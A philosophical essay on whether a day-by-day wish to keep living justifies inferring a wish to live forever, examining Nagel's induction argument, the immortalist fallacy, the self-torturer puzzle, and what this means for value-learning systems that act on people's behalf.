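# From "One More Day" to "Forever": Preferences Justified by Induction and How Far a Value Learner Should Extend Them

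## Preferences, induction and what a value learner has to infer

Whether a person wants to live another day and how long she wants to live overall are separate questions, and her answers may conflict. Suppose Ruth is 60 and in good health. Every morning someone asks whether she would like to live another day, and she always says yes. But when asked how long a life she would like, she says 90 years would be enough. Now suppose she is too ill to answer, and a new treatment would keep her alive well past 90. Whoever acts for her, whether a daughter with power of attorney, a doctor or a computer system that manages her care, has to decide whether to follow her daily answers or her answer about her whole life.

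Ruth has not contradicted herself, because she gave all her yeses before her 61st birthday, and the number 90 concerns mornings that are still thirty years away. The difficulty is in inferring what she will want then from what she wants now. Her morning answer expresses a local preference, a preference between options close to her present situation, such as living another day rather than dying now. "Ruth wants a life without end" would be an unbounded conclusion, a claim about what someone wants with no upper limit. The philosopher Thomas Nagel moved from the local preference to the unbounded conclusion "by a version of mathematical induction", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the same argument to a fictional character. The argument relies on the step premise that if a person wants one more day today, they will want one more day tomorrow. One can ask whether the conclusion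 follows and whether real people's wishes behave as the premise requires. The argument also matters to people who build AI systems, since a system that infers what humans want will have to extrapolate from its evidence somehow.

### Two kinds of induction

Mathematical induction is a way to prove that a statement holds for every whole number from some starting number upward. It requires a proof for the starting number and a proof that whenever the statement holds for one of these numbers, it holds for the next. Suppose a country issues only 4-dollar and 5-dollar coins. These coins can make every whole number of dollars from 12 upward. Three 4s make 12, and any pile worth 12 dollars or more can be turned into one worth exactly one dollar more. If the pile contains a 4, replacing it with a 5 adds a dollar. If it contains only 5s, it is worth at least 15 dollars, and replacing three 5s with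 four 4s adds a dollar. So 12 leads to 13, 13 leads to 14, and so on through every larger amount, including those nobody has checked with coins.

The proof is certain because the step works for every number from 12 up. If the step had worked only for piles worth up to 500 dollars, the proof would have covered amounts only up to 501 dollars.

Enumerative induction shares a name with mathematical induction but is a different kind of reasoning. It goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it makes its conclusions probable without proving them. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives its basic form: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. In David Hume's standard example, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so the next loaf of that appearance will too. The 4- and 5-dollar coins show how this can go wrong. They can make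 8 dollars (two 4s), 9 dollars (a 4 and a 5) and 10 dollars (two 5s). Someone who had tried only those amounts might well expect 11 to work, but it doesn't.

How strongly a run of cases supports the next one depends on the subject as well as the number of cases. *The Problem of Induction*, the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Henderson's replaced, compares the claim that everyone seated on a bus is moving north with the claim that everyone seated on it was born on a prime-numbered day of the month. One passenger is enough to settle the first claim, but a dozen birthdays are almost no evidence about the thirteenth. The same entry points out that a new true premise can undermine a sound induction of this kind. A proof can't be undermined this way. Thousands of yeses from Ruth are good grounds for expecting another tomorrow, but those grounds weaken if she learns this afternoon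 that she has a painful and incurable disease, even though her past answers haven't changed.

Ruth's mornings are enumerative evidence. They make a yes tomorrow very likely, and they may make it likely that the step premise holds on most days, but a mathematical induction needs the premise to hold on every day. Suppose that a yes today leads to a yes tomorrow with a probability of 99.99%, however long the run has lasted. The chance that the run lasts unbroken for the thirty years to Ruth's 90th birthday is then 0.9999 to the power of about 10,957, or roughly one in three. Over a century it falls below 3%. The 99.99% figure is invented, and the real probability would surely change with age and health, but small doubts accumulate in this way whenever someone chains likely steps as if they were certain.

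The opposite mistake is to demand proof for a preference that is justified by induction. A carer would make this mistake by refusing to assume that Ruth would want to wake up tomorrow just because nobody had proved it.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

So far "what Ruth wants" has stood for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, "A prefers X to Y". "Ruth wants to live to 90" leaves open whether she is comparing it with dying at 70 or living to 120. Her word "enough" might mean that she would turn down a 91st year, or only that she would not feel cheated without one.

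A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Under the simplest rule in the encyclopedia entry, someone who picks X when Y was also available considers X at least as good as Y. Ruth takes a blood-pressure tablet each morning when she could leave it in the box, so the observer infers that she prefers taking it to a higher risk of an early death. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but according to the entry, economists have largely not followed this radical proposal. One objection is that people seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the entry's example of particular configurations of Paradise. People cannot choose endless life either, so an observer has no choices from which to infer a preference for it.

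A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Ruth's "90 would be enough" is one, and so are answers to surveys on desired length of life. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) mentions two familiar difficulties with stated preferences. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of the question can influence the answer. "How long would you like to live?" and "At what age would you like to die?" ask for the same number, but I would not be surprised to hear 100 in reply to the first and 85 to the second.

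A reflective preference is one that a person would hold or endorse after informed and careful thought. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for deliberation with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Ruth might read up on the health of people of 95, talk to a friend of that age, think it over for a month and settle on "as long as I still recognise my family". No one could have learned that from the tablets or the number 90. There seems to be no easy way to work out a person's reflective preferences from the ones they have now. Extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and were more as they wish to be, extends the idea and has the same problem.

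Franklin and colleagues point out that the demand for calm and full information is itself a preference about preferences, which they call a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Ruth is one of them, there is a case for counting her frightened wish at three in the morning to go on living, and a filter that passes only calm wishes would discard it.

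### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that contemporary theorists typically take these numbers to measure preference, whereas Bentham and Mill took them to measure pleasure or happiness. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

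Suppose doctors offer Ruth an operation. Without it she will live 15 more years. With it she has a 90% chance of 20 more years and a 10% chance of dying on the table. Give death now a utility of 0, 15 years a utility of 8, and 20 years a utility of 9.5. Then:

- operation: 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.55
- no operation: 8

She should have the operation. But if the utility of 15 years rises from 8 to 9, she should decline it, even though she still ranks 20 years first, then 15, then death. The encyclopedia makes the same point with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. When a choice involves risk, the right decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. Ruth's morning answers rank another day above death now, but they don't show how large a risk she would take to get it.

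*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory, and a life of unlimited length is an obvious case where this challenge arises.

### Value learning

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Much current practice uses preferences as the evidence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how developers fine-tune language models on preference data as a substitute for values, and traces the habit to the economic theory of revealed preference. But the evidence never covers everything a person values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure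 of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem, and illustrates it with a scorpion he wouldn't want in his bedroom, a preference he has never had occasion to show. A system can be right about every value a person's behaviour reveals and still be wrong about all the others. The problem grows with the system's power. Software that picks the next song only needs to be right about songs, but a system that could add centuries to human life would need to be right about outcomes that nobody has lived through. Such a system can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because if it withholds the treatment, Ruth dies at the usual age, and she may not have wanted that either.

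People's choices and statements can both help predict what they would choose in similar cases. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict what the participant would pick from 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two observed choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did, though the instructions worked better for about a quarter of participants. But the researchers designed the new lotteries to resemble the old ones, so the result covers only short extrapolations, and the one from Ruth's mornings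 to her 900th birthday is very long.

Long extensions can fail without anyone noticing. In an early paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) retells a parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, and the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Soares calls the equivalent mistake about values an "unforeseen induction", and the induction he has in mind is enumerative. Ruth's record has a gap of this sort. It covers thousands of mornings, but on every one she was under 61, was in fair health and had living friends. Soares wanted a system to notice the dimensions on which its data give little information, and to ask people about them. He also saw that this would be hard, since the system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns before it got to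 anything that mattered.

De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful, because people want many things for the sake of other things. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably does so to avoid the flu, and a system that has inferred the reason can predict what they would want in cases it has never seen. A bare utility function can record that Ruth prefers another day, but not why. If she wants tomorrow because her granddaughter is coming to visit, her preference may extend past 90 quite differently than if she simply dreaded dying. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about a wish based on a false belief. Ruth's choice of 90 could be such a wish, if she made it because she believed that everyone older is bedridden.

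Asking about a preference may also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers with different time horizons, and that interaction helps to construct them as well as reveal them. A system fitted to a snapshot could misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. Ruth's answer each morning is such a snapshot, and a machine that asks her daily whether she would like to go on living may change her view.

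### Four wishes about a longer life

Before extending Ruth's wish, whoever acts for her has to know which wish it is. Four are easy to run together.

She may prefer living a while longer to dying today, which is what her morning answer expresses. A person can have this preference on a given day and have no view about the year 2100.

She may want a very long life, say 150 or 1,000 healthy years. Lengthening healthy human life well beyond the longest known lifespans is usually called radical life extension. Even a thousand years is still finite, and someone who wants them might want to stop there.

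Ruth may want the option to continue. She might want to decide at 90 whether to have another year, and again at 91, without now wanting to live to any particular age. She could even expect to say no at 90 and still be glad of the choice.

Or she may want a life that cannot end, whether by illness, accident or her own decision. This might horrify someone who would gladly live a thousand years and then choose whether to continue.

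Observed choices are poor evidence for distinguishing the last two wishes. Suppose Ruth could have either of two futures, with exactly the same days for as long as anyone observes her. In one she could stop on any morning but never does, and in the other she has no way to stop. An observer would record the same life in both, yet Ruth might reasonably rate the future in which she could stop far above the other. The economist Amartya Sen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, argued that an alternative can matter to people because it gives them the freedom to reject it. If Ruth ever said that she wanted to live forever, her carers would still have to ask whether she wanted to be able to stop.

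## Nagel's weekly choice: from another week to living forever

In a few lines of *The view from nowhere*, Thomas Nagel (1986) argues for wanting to live forever. He assumes there is no afterlife and calls death a great curse. If he had to pick either death five minutes from now or one more week of life, he writes, he "would always choose" the week. From this he infers, by his version of mathematical induction, that he would be glad to live forever.

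He limits the weekly choice to cases where dying would not prevent an even greater evil, because death can be palatable to someone who knows that it will prevent one. A soldier who falls on a grenade to save his friends is therefore not a counterexample. The evil can also be one that the person herself would suffer. *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019), by the philosopher A. W. Moore, gives endless suffering as an example.

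How much Nagel is claiming depends on what counts as a greater evil. If only things like torture count, he would choose another week however bored or lonely he was. If unbearable boredom counts too, he is claiming only that he would keep living as long as life was bearable. Even Bernard Williams, who thought an endless life would become unbearably tedious, could agree with that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky cut the argument down to three sentences in chapter 39 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online in instalments from 2010. His Harry, a boy with a scientific education, is arguing with Dumbledore, the old headmaster, who thinks people should accept death. Harry wants to live another day, and he is sure that tomorrow he will want another. He leaves out the proviso and concludes that he wants to live forever, "proof by induction on the positive integers".

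Readers of the novel have argued online about whether Harry means it. One took the line for a joke and linked to places where Yudkowsky had presented it as one. Another answered that everything Harry says around it is sincere, and that Harry seems to think he has refuted Dumbledore. A third thought it was a rhetorical device. Dumbledore talks about death as something far off, and Harry wants him to imagine welcoming it on a particular day when he hadn't welcomed it the day before. This third reading seems the most plausible, because it explains how Harry can be sincere while using an obviously flawed argument.

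Yudkowsky had already defended the conclusion on other grounds. In 2007 he argued that if life is good and death is bad, a rule that reverses this above some age is a needless special case, and he asked at exactly what age the reversal was supposed to happen. In *How to Seem (and Be) Deep*, from the same year, he recalled telling a discussion group that someone already immortal would not choose to die to gain any of the benefits people claim for death. Neither argument is an induction, but the demand for an exact age gives Harry's argument much of its force, since anyone who rejects his argument seems obliged to name the day on which the wish stops.

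### The argument written out

Take Ruth again, and call this week week 1. Let W(n) mean "in week n she prefers another week to dying now". The argument is then:

- Base: W(1).
- Step: for every n, if W(n) then W(n+1).
- Conclusion: for every n, W(n).

The argument's form is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to deny the base or the step. Ruth's answer this morning supplies the base. The step is the step premise with weeks in place of days. Taken literally, Harry's second sentence is weaker than that premise, because "tomorrow I will still want to live one more day" covers only one day. He must mean that he could truthfully repeat the sentence on every later day.

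We can include Nagel's proviso in the definition, so that W(n) means that she prefers another week unless her death would prevent a greater evil. The conclusion then has the same exception, and it leaves open whether the exception will ever apply. That is a serious omission when the number of weeks is unlimited.

### From every week to all of them

An essayist in The Philosophers' Magazine, who would choose the extra week every time, regards this as "equivalent to choosing to live forever". The outcome is the same, since Ruth will live forever if she accepts every week on offer and nothing else kills her. But the conclusion of the induction is about an endless series of wishes, each for a single week, which is different from having one wish today for an endless life.

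Suppose Ruth's brother comes to stay. Every Sunday, however long he has been there, she is glad for him to stay another week. She might still be dismayed if he announced on the first Sunday that he would never leave.

Moore makes the same point about life. He grants that his weekly choices would keep him alive forever, yet he might be appalled at that prospect, perhaps because he thinks his inevitable death gives life urgency and meaning. He still might never want these to be his last five minutes. These attitudes are consistent, so W(n) can be true for every n even if the person doesn't want to live forever.

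A similar gap appears in mathematics. The number 1 is finite, and if n is finite then so is n + 1, so by induction every whole number is finite. It does not follow that there are finitely many whole numbers. Induction shows that each member of a series has a property, but the series as a whole may lack it. However long Ruth lives, she will have lived a finite number of weeks, so she will never be able to report whether she is glad to have lived forever.

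The philosopher Phillip Bricker has both wishes and traces them to different sources in *On Living Forever* (1985). He first looks at his life from within and finds that he never wants to be at the end of it. This requires only that every year be followed by another. He then looks at his life from outside and judges that a longer life is better if the added years are worth living.

Bricker separates these because the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that some infinities are larger than others. A life with one year for every whole number has no last year, but Bricker argues that a still longer life is conceivable. He is sure that he never wants to be eating his last Thai dinner, but less sure how he would feel about infinitely many further years without Thai food. Ruth doesn't need to consider lives that long, but the distinction applies to her too. She gives her weekly answers from within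 her life, while a wish for an endless life would need a judgement from without. She either has not made that judgement or has made it in favour of 90 years.

So the argument needs a further premise. The premise could be that if she will want each week when it comes, then she now wants all of them together, but her brother's visit is a counterexample to the general principle. Or it could be that she now wants whatever her later selves will want. Some people defer to their future selves in this way, but not everyone does. For example, a man who dreads severe dementia may refuse in advance any treatment that would prolong his life with it, even though he expects he would be content to go on by then.

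On a weaker reading of Nagel's conclusion, being "glad to live forever" might mean only being glad to be alive at every point in an endless life, which requires no wish about that life as a whole. But preferring another week to death is weaker than being glad of that week. Many people would choose another week in a dull hospital ward over dying in five minutes, but would not be glad to spend a week there.

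### Whether "always" assumes the conclusion

Nagel writes that he would *always* choose another week. If "always" means "in every week, however many have passed", then he has already asserted W(n) for every n, which is what the induction was supposed to prove.

Nagel may mean only that he would choose another week whenever anyone asked him in circumstances like his present ones. That gives him the base case, but his evidence for the inductive step is only enumerative, like Ruth's record of mornings. Moore notes that Nagel once wondered whether Williams was "more easily bored than I", and that the two men may differ in temperament as much as in intellect. But Nagel is presenting an argument, not just reporting his tastes, so he needs a reason to think that the step never fails.

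One possible reason is that a single week, or a single day, is too short to make the difference between wanting to live and wanting to die. In 2013, *Fight Aging!*, a website that campaigns for longer healthy lives, quoted an article containing a version of this argument in its post *Arguing By Induction For an Absence of Boredom*. The article begins with a person who lives a fulfilling life until a sudden heart attack. A second person lives the same life plus one day, a Tuesday. Why should that Tuesday be meaningless, when all the earlier Tuesdays were worth living? A third person lives until Wednesday, and so on for any number of people.

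This version is about whether each day is worth living, not what anyone chooses. It also compares different people, so none of them has to decide anything. Fight Aging!'s writer concedes that induction can't prove conjectures about human nature, at least not yet, and treats the argument as a way to persuade. It is quite good as persuasion, because it challenges people who are sure they want to live next week and equally sure they will want to die at 95. The writer asks what would change their minds if they still had their health and vigour.

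But a series of small steps can lead somewhere that no single step does. Someone who is a child today will, it seems, still be a child tomorrow, yet 80-year-olds are not children. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap. A commenter on *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied it to lifespans. The commenter asked how many times readers would press a button that gave everybody one extra year of youthful life, and was much more hesitant about a single button that multiplied lifespans by 100 or 10,000. If boredom builds up as gradually as a heap loses grains, life may eventually stop being worth living even though it doesn't stop on any particular day. Being unable to name the exact age is then no more of a problem than being unable to name the exact day on which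 a child grew up.

The wish to live another week can also end suddenly, because a diagnosis, a bereavement or a war can come within a week, without any warning the week before.

The essayist in The Philosophers' Magazine has a better defence of the step. Even if Ruth eventually loses every project that gives her life meaning, she may still prefer living to dying, just as a bored passenger on a transatlantic flight, with only a crossword for amusement, does not want the plane to explode. If this is right, running out of projects is not enough to make W(n) false. The essayist admits, though, that boredom can become so extreme that nothing is even mildly enjoyable, and that such a life would not be worth choosing.

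Ruth can't easily tell whether she would ever reach that point. Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, describes several ways a person might escape endless boredom, such as finding infinitely many projects that suit her personality, or forgetting old ones and taking them up again. All of them depend on traits that Ruth probably can't assess now. If she says "I would always choose another week", she is predicting the choices of someone with thousands of years of experience that she lacks.

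### How long a wish lasts if it can fail

Small chances of failure add up over weeks as they did over Ruth's mornings. Suppose her wish for another week has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each week, whatever happened in earlier weeks. At 52 weeks to the year, the chance that it lasts 100 years is 0.9999 to the power of 5,200, or about 0.59, and the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is 0.9999 to the power of 52,000, or about 0.006. Half the people with such a wish would lose it within about 133 years.

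A lower constant rate only delays the loss of the wish. At one in a billion per week, half of them would still have the wish after 13 million years, but the chance that it lasts forever is zero.

For the wish to have a positive chance of lasting forever, the failure rate has to fall, and it has to fall fast enough. Let p(n) be the chance that the wish fails in week n if it has lasted until then. The chance that it never fails is the infinite product

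(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3)) × …

If no p(n) equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is finite.

A rate that shrinks towards zero may not be enough. If p(n) = 1/(10,000 + n), the chance that the wish survives N weeks is 10,000/(10,000 + N), which approaches zero as N grows. But if the rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, the weekly rates sum to 1.04, and the wish has about a 0.35 chance of never failing.

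| Weekly chance of failure | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, constant | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 1 in (10,000 + n) | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000, halving every century | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the risk of no longer wanting another week halves every century, nearly all of that risk comes early. Someone who still wanted another week after 700 years would have a better than 99% chance of always wanting one.

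Nobody knows which pattern a very long human life would follow. People might get better at living with practice, which would lower the rate. *Can the mind stay young forever?* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's view that more experience necessarily brings more loss, in the form of paths not travelled and moments that one can never have again. If these losses weigh on people, the rate could rise.

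Wanting another week throughout an ordinary lifetime is weak evidence that Ruth will always want one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will always want another week, and a 90% chance that she has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per week of ceasing to want one. Forty years of wanting another week should raise the 10% to about 12%. A thousand years would raise it to about 95%, but she doesn't have a thousand years of evidence. One reader of Yudkowsky's novel made a related complaint about Harry, who elsewhere updates probabilities on evidence. The reader objected that to be sure of his conclusion now, Harry would have to be certain in advance that no experience in an infinite series would change his mind.

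The same arithmetic applies to death. *Transhumanist Immortality* (García-Barranquero, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who distinguishes an immortal being, which has no chance of dying in any future period, from one that has merely stopped ageing. The second still has some chance of dying each year, though the chance does not grow. If an ageless Ruth had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each week, and the same chance of losing her wish, either would be equally likely to happen first. Her wish would only have to last as long as she did, which is much more likely than its lasting forever.

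### One choice or many

Nagel imagines an offer that is repeated every week, and Ruth can turn it down in any week. Moore instead imagines an elixir that would make you immortal on whatever terms you liked, for example as a healthy 20-year-old whose loved ones are immortal too. But its effects are irreversible, and suicide is not an option. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of the Karel Čapek play that Williams wrote about, has an elixir that gives her about 300 years at a time, and she eventually refuses a second dose. Her choice is closer to Nagel's than to Moore's because she can stop taking the elixir.

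Someone could accept every weekly offer and reasonably refuse Moore's elixir. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that an endless life would go bad and never recover. Both arrangements give her the same life if it stays good, but only the weekly offer gives her a way out if it goes bad. She should therefore prefer the weekly offer, even though she is 99% sure she would never use the way out. If an endless bad life frightens her enough, she should also prefer an ordinary death to the elixir.

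With a weekly choice, if the first no is final, one bad week can end a life that would have been good again by the following month. The failure rate in the calculation then includes every passing despair. If the people in charge of the offer waited for two noes in a row, the rate would drop from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100 million, and the chance of the arrangement lasting 1,000 years would rise from 0.006 to more than 0.999. This assumes that bad weeks are independent, which they usually aren't, because someone who wants to die this week is more likely than usual to want to die next week too. Even so, the length of Ruth's life could depend heavily on the rule for counting her answers.

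Nagel's alternative is also unusual, since death in five minutes leaves no time to say goodbye. Ruth might reject it for that reason in any week of her life, even one when she would be content to hear that she had a year left. To find out how long she wants to live, someone would also have to ask her about deaths further in the future.

She may also recoil from choosing death at all. *Should we want to die?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two common injunctions that are in tension, "Accept mortality" and "Don't choose death". One way to reconcile them is to aim for a natural human lifespan and then die a natural death. Someone who followed both would accept another week every time Nagel offered it, because refusing would be choosing death. She might still hope to die at about 90 without having to choose it. An observer could then learn from her answers how she felt about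 ending her own life, but very little about how long she wanted to live.

Even the essayist in The Philosophers' Magazine, who treats the weekly choices as a choice to live forever, ends by wishing for the option to continue, asking for at least a few million years, after which "I'll see how it goes".

### The immortalist fallacy

Hauskeller uses the term "immortalist fallacy" for the inference from not wanting to die to wanting to live forever. He is criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument García-Barranquero sets out in four steps: (1) people normally appreciate being alive; (2) so they normally desire not to die; (3) they therefore have an implicit desire for an indefinite extension of their lives; (4) so they normally desire to live, potentially, forever. Bostrom doesn't use induction, but he also infers a wish with no upper limit from what people want in ordinary conditions.

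Hauskeller replies that most people will deny that they want to die, and that most may also deny that they want to live forever. These denials are consistent if the first is about dying now and the second is about never dying, even though the only way to avoid living forever is to die. Philosophical Disquisitions quotes Moore's version: "I might never want to die without wanting never to die." Hauskeller also argues that if not wanting to die showed that living forever was good for someone, then not wanting to live forever would show that dying was good for them and that life was an evil, which nobody believes.

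García-Barranquero thinks the trouble lies in the word "normally". It could mean "ideally", "most of the time" or "for most people", and the argument changes with the meaning. He replaces it with "under these circumstances". Ruth does not want to die under these circumstances, as a mortal woman of 60, and she can't know what she would say under others. He suggests that death might be a "salvation" for someone already immortal.

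The amendment is useful because anyone who asserts the step premise must then say which circumstances are supposed to stay the same. But García-Barranquero also claims that a person who does not want to live forever must want to die under some specific circumstances. Moore's example counts against this claim. Someone can want her life to have an end, because the end gives it urgency, even if there are no circumstances in which she would want to die.

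García-Barranquero's suggestion about immortals also conflicts with Yudkowsky's guess that they would refuse to die for any supposed benefit. Both are speculating, since no one is immortal. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, in a comment that García-Barranquero reports, takes the more radical view that it is incoherent to have any opinion about how attractive it would be to live forever, or to 1,000, or even to 100. His reason is that whether someone wants to die depends on how good her life is at the time and how good she expects it to be afterwards. This view would rule out both Nagel's conclusion and Ruth's figure of 90. It seems too strong, since people can and do have conditional wishes. Bricker, for example, wants to live to 100 and far beyond, provided he keeps his wits and has a fair balance of pleasure over pain.

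The charge of fallacy may also not apply to many of the people it is aimed at. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that most supporters of life extension oppose involuntary death but do not want involuntary immortality, and adds that Hauskeller eventually acknowledges this. Supporters do sometimes conflate living forever with living as long as one wants. In The Freethinker's *What we talk about when we talk about immortality* (2026), a self-described immortalist defines an immortalist first as someone who thinks you should live forever, then as someone who thinks you should be able to live as long as you want. Ruth's daughter could act on the second definition without knowing whether her mother wants to live forever, by agreeing to the new treatment as long as Ruth would be able to stop it later.

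## The self-torturer and the immortal's wine: steps that each look good

A person can like every step in a series and still hate where the steps lead, even if the series is finite and her tastes never change. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, made this point with a man who wears an electric device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a device with 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 to 1,000. At 0 he feels nothing, and at 1,000 the pain is excruciating. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings but can easily tell distant ones apart. Once a week he may try them all before returning to his current setting and deciding whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

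Every week the offer looks excellent, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. After 1,000 weeks, or a little over 19 years, he has $10 million and is in agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman write in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that by then he would gladly return all the money, and even pay extra, to be back at the start. Quinn thought most people were like this man in some way. One more bite of cake gives pleasure without changing anyone's figure, but thousands of bites do change it.

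### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle rests on three claims about the man's preferences:

- Steps: for every setting n from 0 to 999, he prefers stopping at n + 1 to stopping at n.
- Transitivity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
- Ends: he prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000.

These three claims can't all be true, though any two of them can. He prefers 1 to 0 and 2 to 1, so by transitivity he prefers 2 to 0. He also prefers 3 to 2, so he prefers 3 to 0. After 999 inferences of this kind he prefers 1,000 to 0, which contradicts the third claim.

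Orthodox decision theory requires preferences to be transitive. If his preferences are circular, no utility function can represent them, because utility would have to rise at every step from 0 to 1,000 and yet be lower at 1,000 than at 0. Circular preferences also expose a person to what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose someone lets the man return to 0 for $10,005,000 and then offers him the same thousand steps again. If he follows his preferences, he goes through 19 years of mounting pain on each circuit and ends it $5,000 poorer.

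Nagel's weekly choice has a similar structure, since dying now and dying a week from now are neighbouring lengths of life. But transitivity applies to preferences a person holds at the same time. At 60, Ruth may prefer a life of 90 years to one of 91, and at 90 she may prefer 91, without breaking transitivity. So we can't work out what she wants now by chaining together answers she gives in different weeks.

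### Where the self-torturer should stop

Quinn's advice was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Suppose the man chooses 50. When he gets there, setting 51 feels no different and still pays $10,000, so he needs a reason not to change his plan. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) discusses an approach that bases this reason on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. People who drop every plan as soon as something better comes along can't carry out long plans, which is some reason to stop at 50. But it would have been just as good a reason to stop at 51 if he had chosen 51.

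He may also choose badly. Budolfson (2024) points out in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that trying a pain for a moment doesn't teach anyone what it is like to live with it, or what a fortune is worth to someone living with that pain. Ruth's figure of 90 is also a planned stopping point, and she chose it thirty years ahead.

Budolfson also gives the orthodox reply that some single step must make the man worse off. If every setting has a value for him, the change in value from the first setting to the last is the sum of the thousand changes between neighbouring settings. That sum is negative, so at least one of the changes must be negative.

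For example, suppose that n payments are worth 20√n to him, so each payment adds less value than the one before, and that each setting adds one unit of pain.

| Setting | Value of money | Cost of pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 141.4 | 50 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 209.8 | 110 | 99.8 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 632.5 | 1,000 | −367.5 |

The self-torturer should stop at setting 100, with $1 million. Moving to 101 would lower his total by about 0.0025, far too little for him to notice, which may be why every step looks good. He doesn't need to find the exact peak, since going ten settings too far lowers his total by only 0.2.

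One setting might hurt slightly more than another even if the man can't feel the difference when he compares them. Tenenbaum and Raffman report an argument for this by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who imagine that the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This would be evidence that the second is slightly worse, even if he could never tell from a single comparison. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and that what he would say at other times doesn't show that he feels a difference now.

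They also object that the orthodox view is wrong about single offers. In Budolfson's version, a man starts at the best setting, with the money and pain that go with it, and gets one chance to move up for another $10,000. On the orthodox view he should refuse, but most people would surely take the money. In the example above, though, taking it would make him only 0.0025 worse off, so the orthodox view implies only that he makes a tiny mistake.

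Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker is harder to deal with. Each cigarette gives him the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The trade-off is identical every time, so they argue that orthodox theory allows him only to smoke every time or never. Smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible, yet the theory can't recommend it unless his preferences change.

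Their own solution is that most human aims are vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives their example of writing a book. No single writing session is essential, and on many days the writer would rather do something else, but if she did something else on all of those days, there would be no book. So she has to write often enough, though not on any particular day. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop somewhere before the end, though he could reasonably accept any single offer if it came alone.

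To show that the series matters, they describe an amnesiac who each week forgets the earlier offers and has no reason to expect more. He ends up in the same agony but doesn't seem irrational, because he never knew he was facing a series of offers. Someone who answers Nagel's question about a single week may also not be thinking about a series, and might answer differently if she were.

*Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, by Luke Elson, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not shown that the puzzle is more than the sorites paradox. If he is right, the Steps claim is as suspect as the claim that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and the puzzle gives nobody a reason to revise decision theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the puzzle remains even if each step hurts slightly but noticeably more. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?*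 (2016), adds that the wish to avoid pain is graded, not vague, since less pain is always better.

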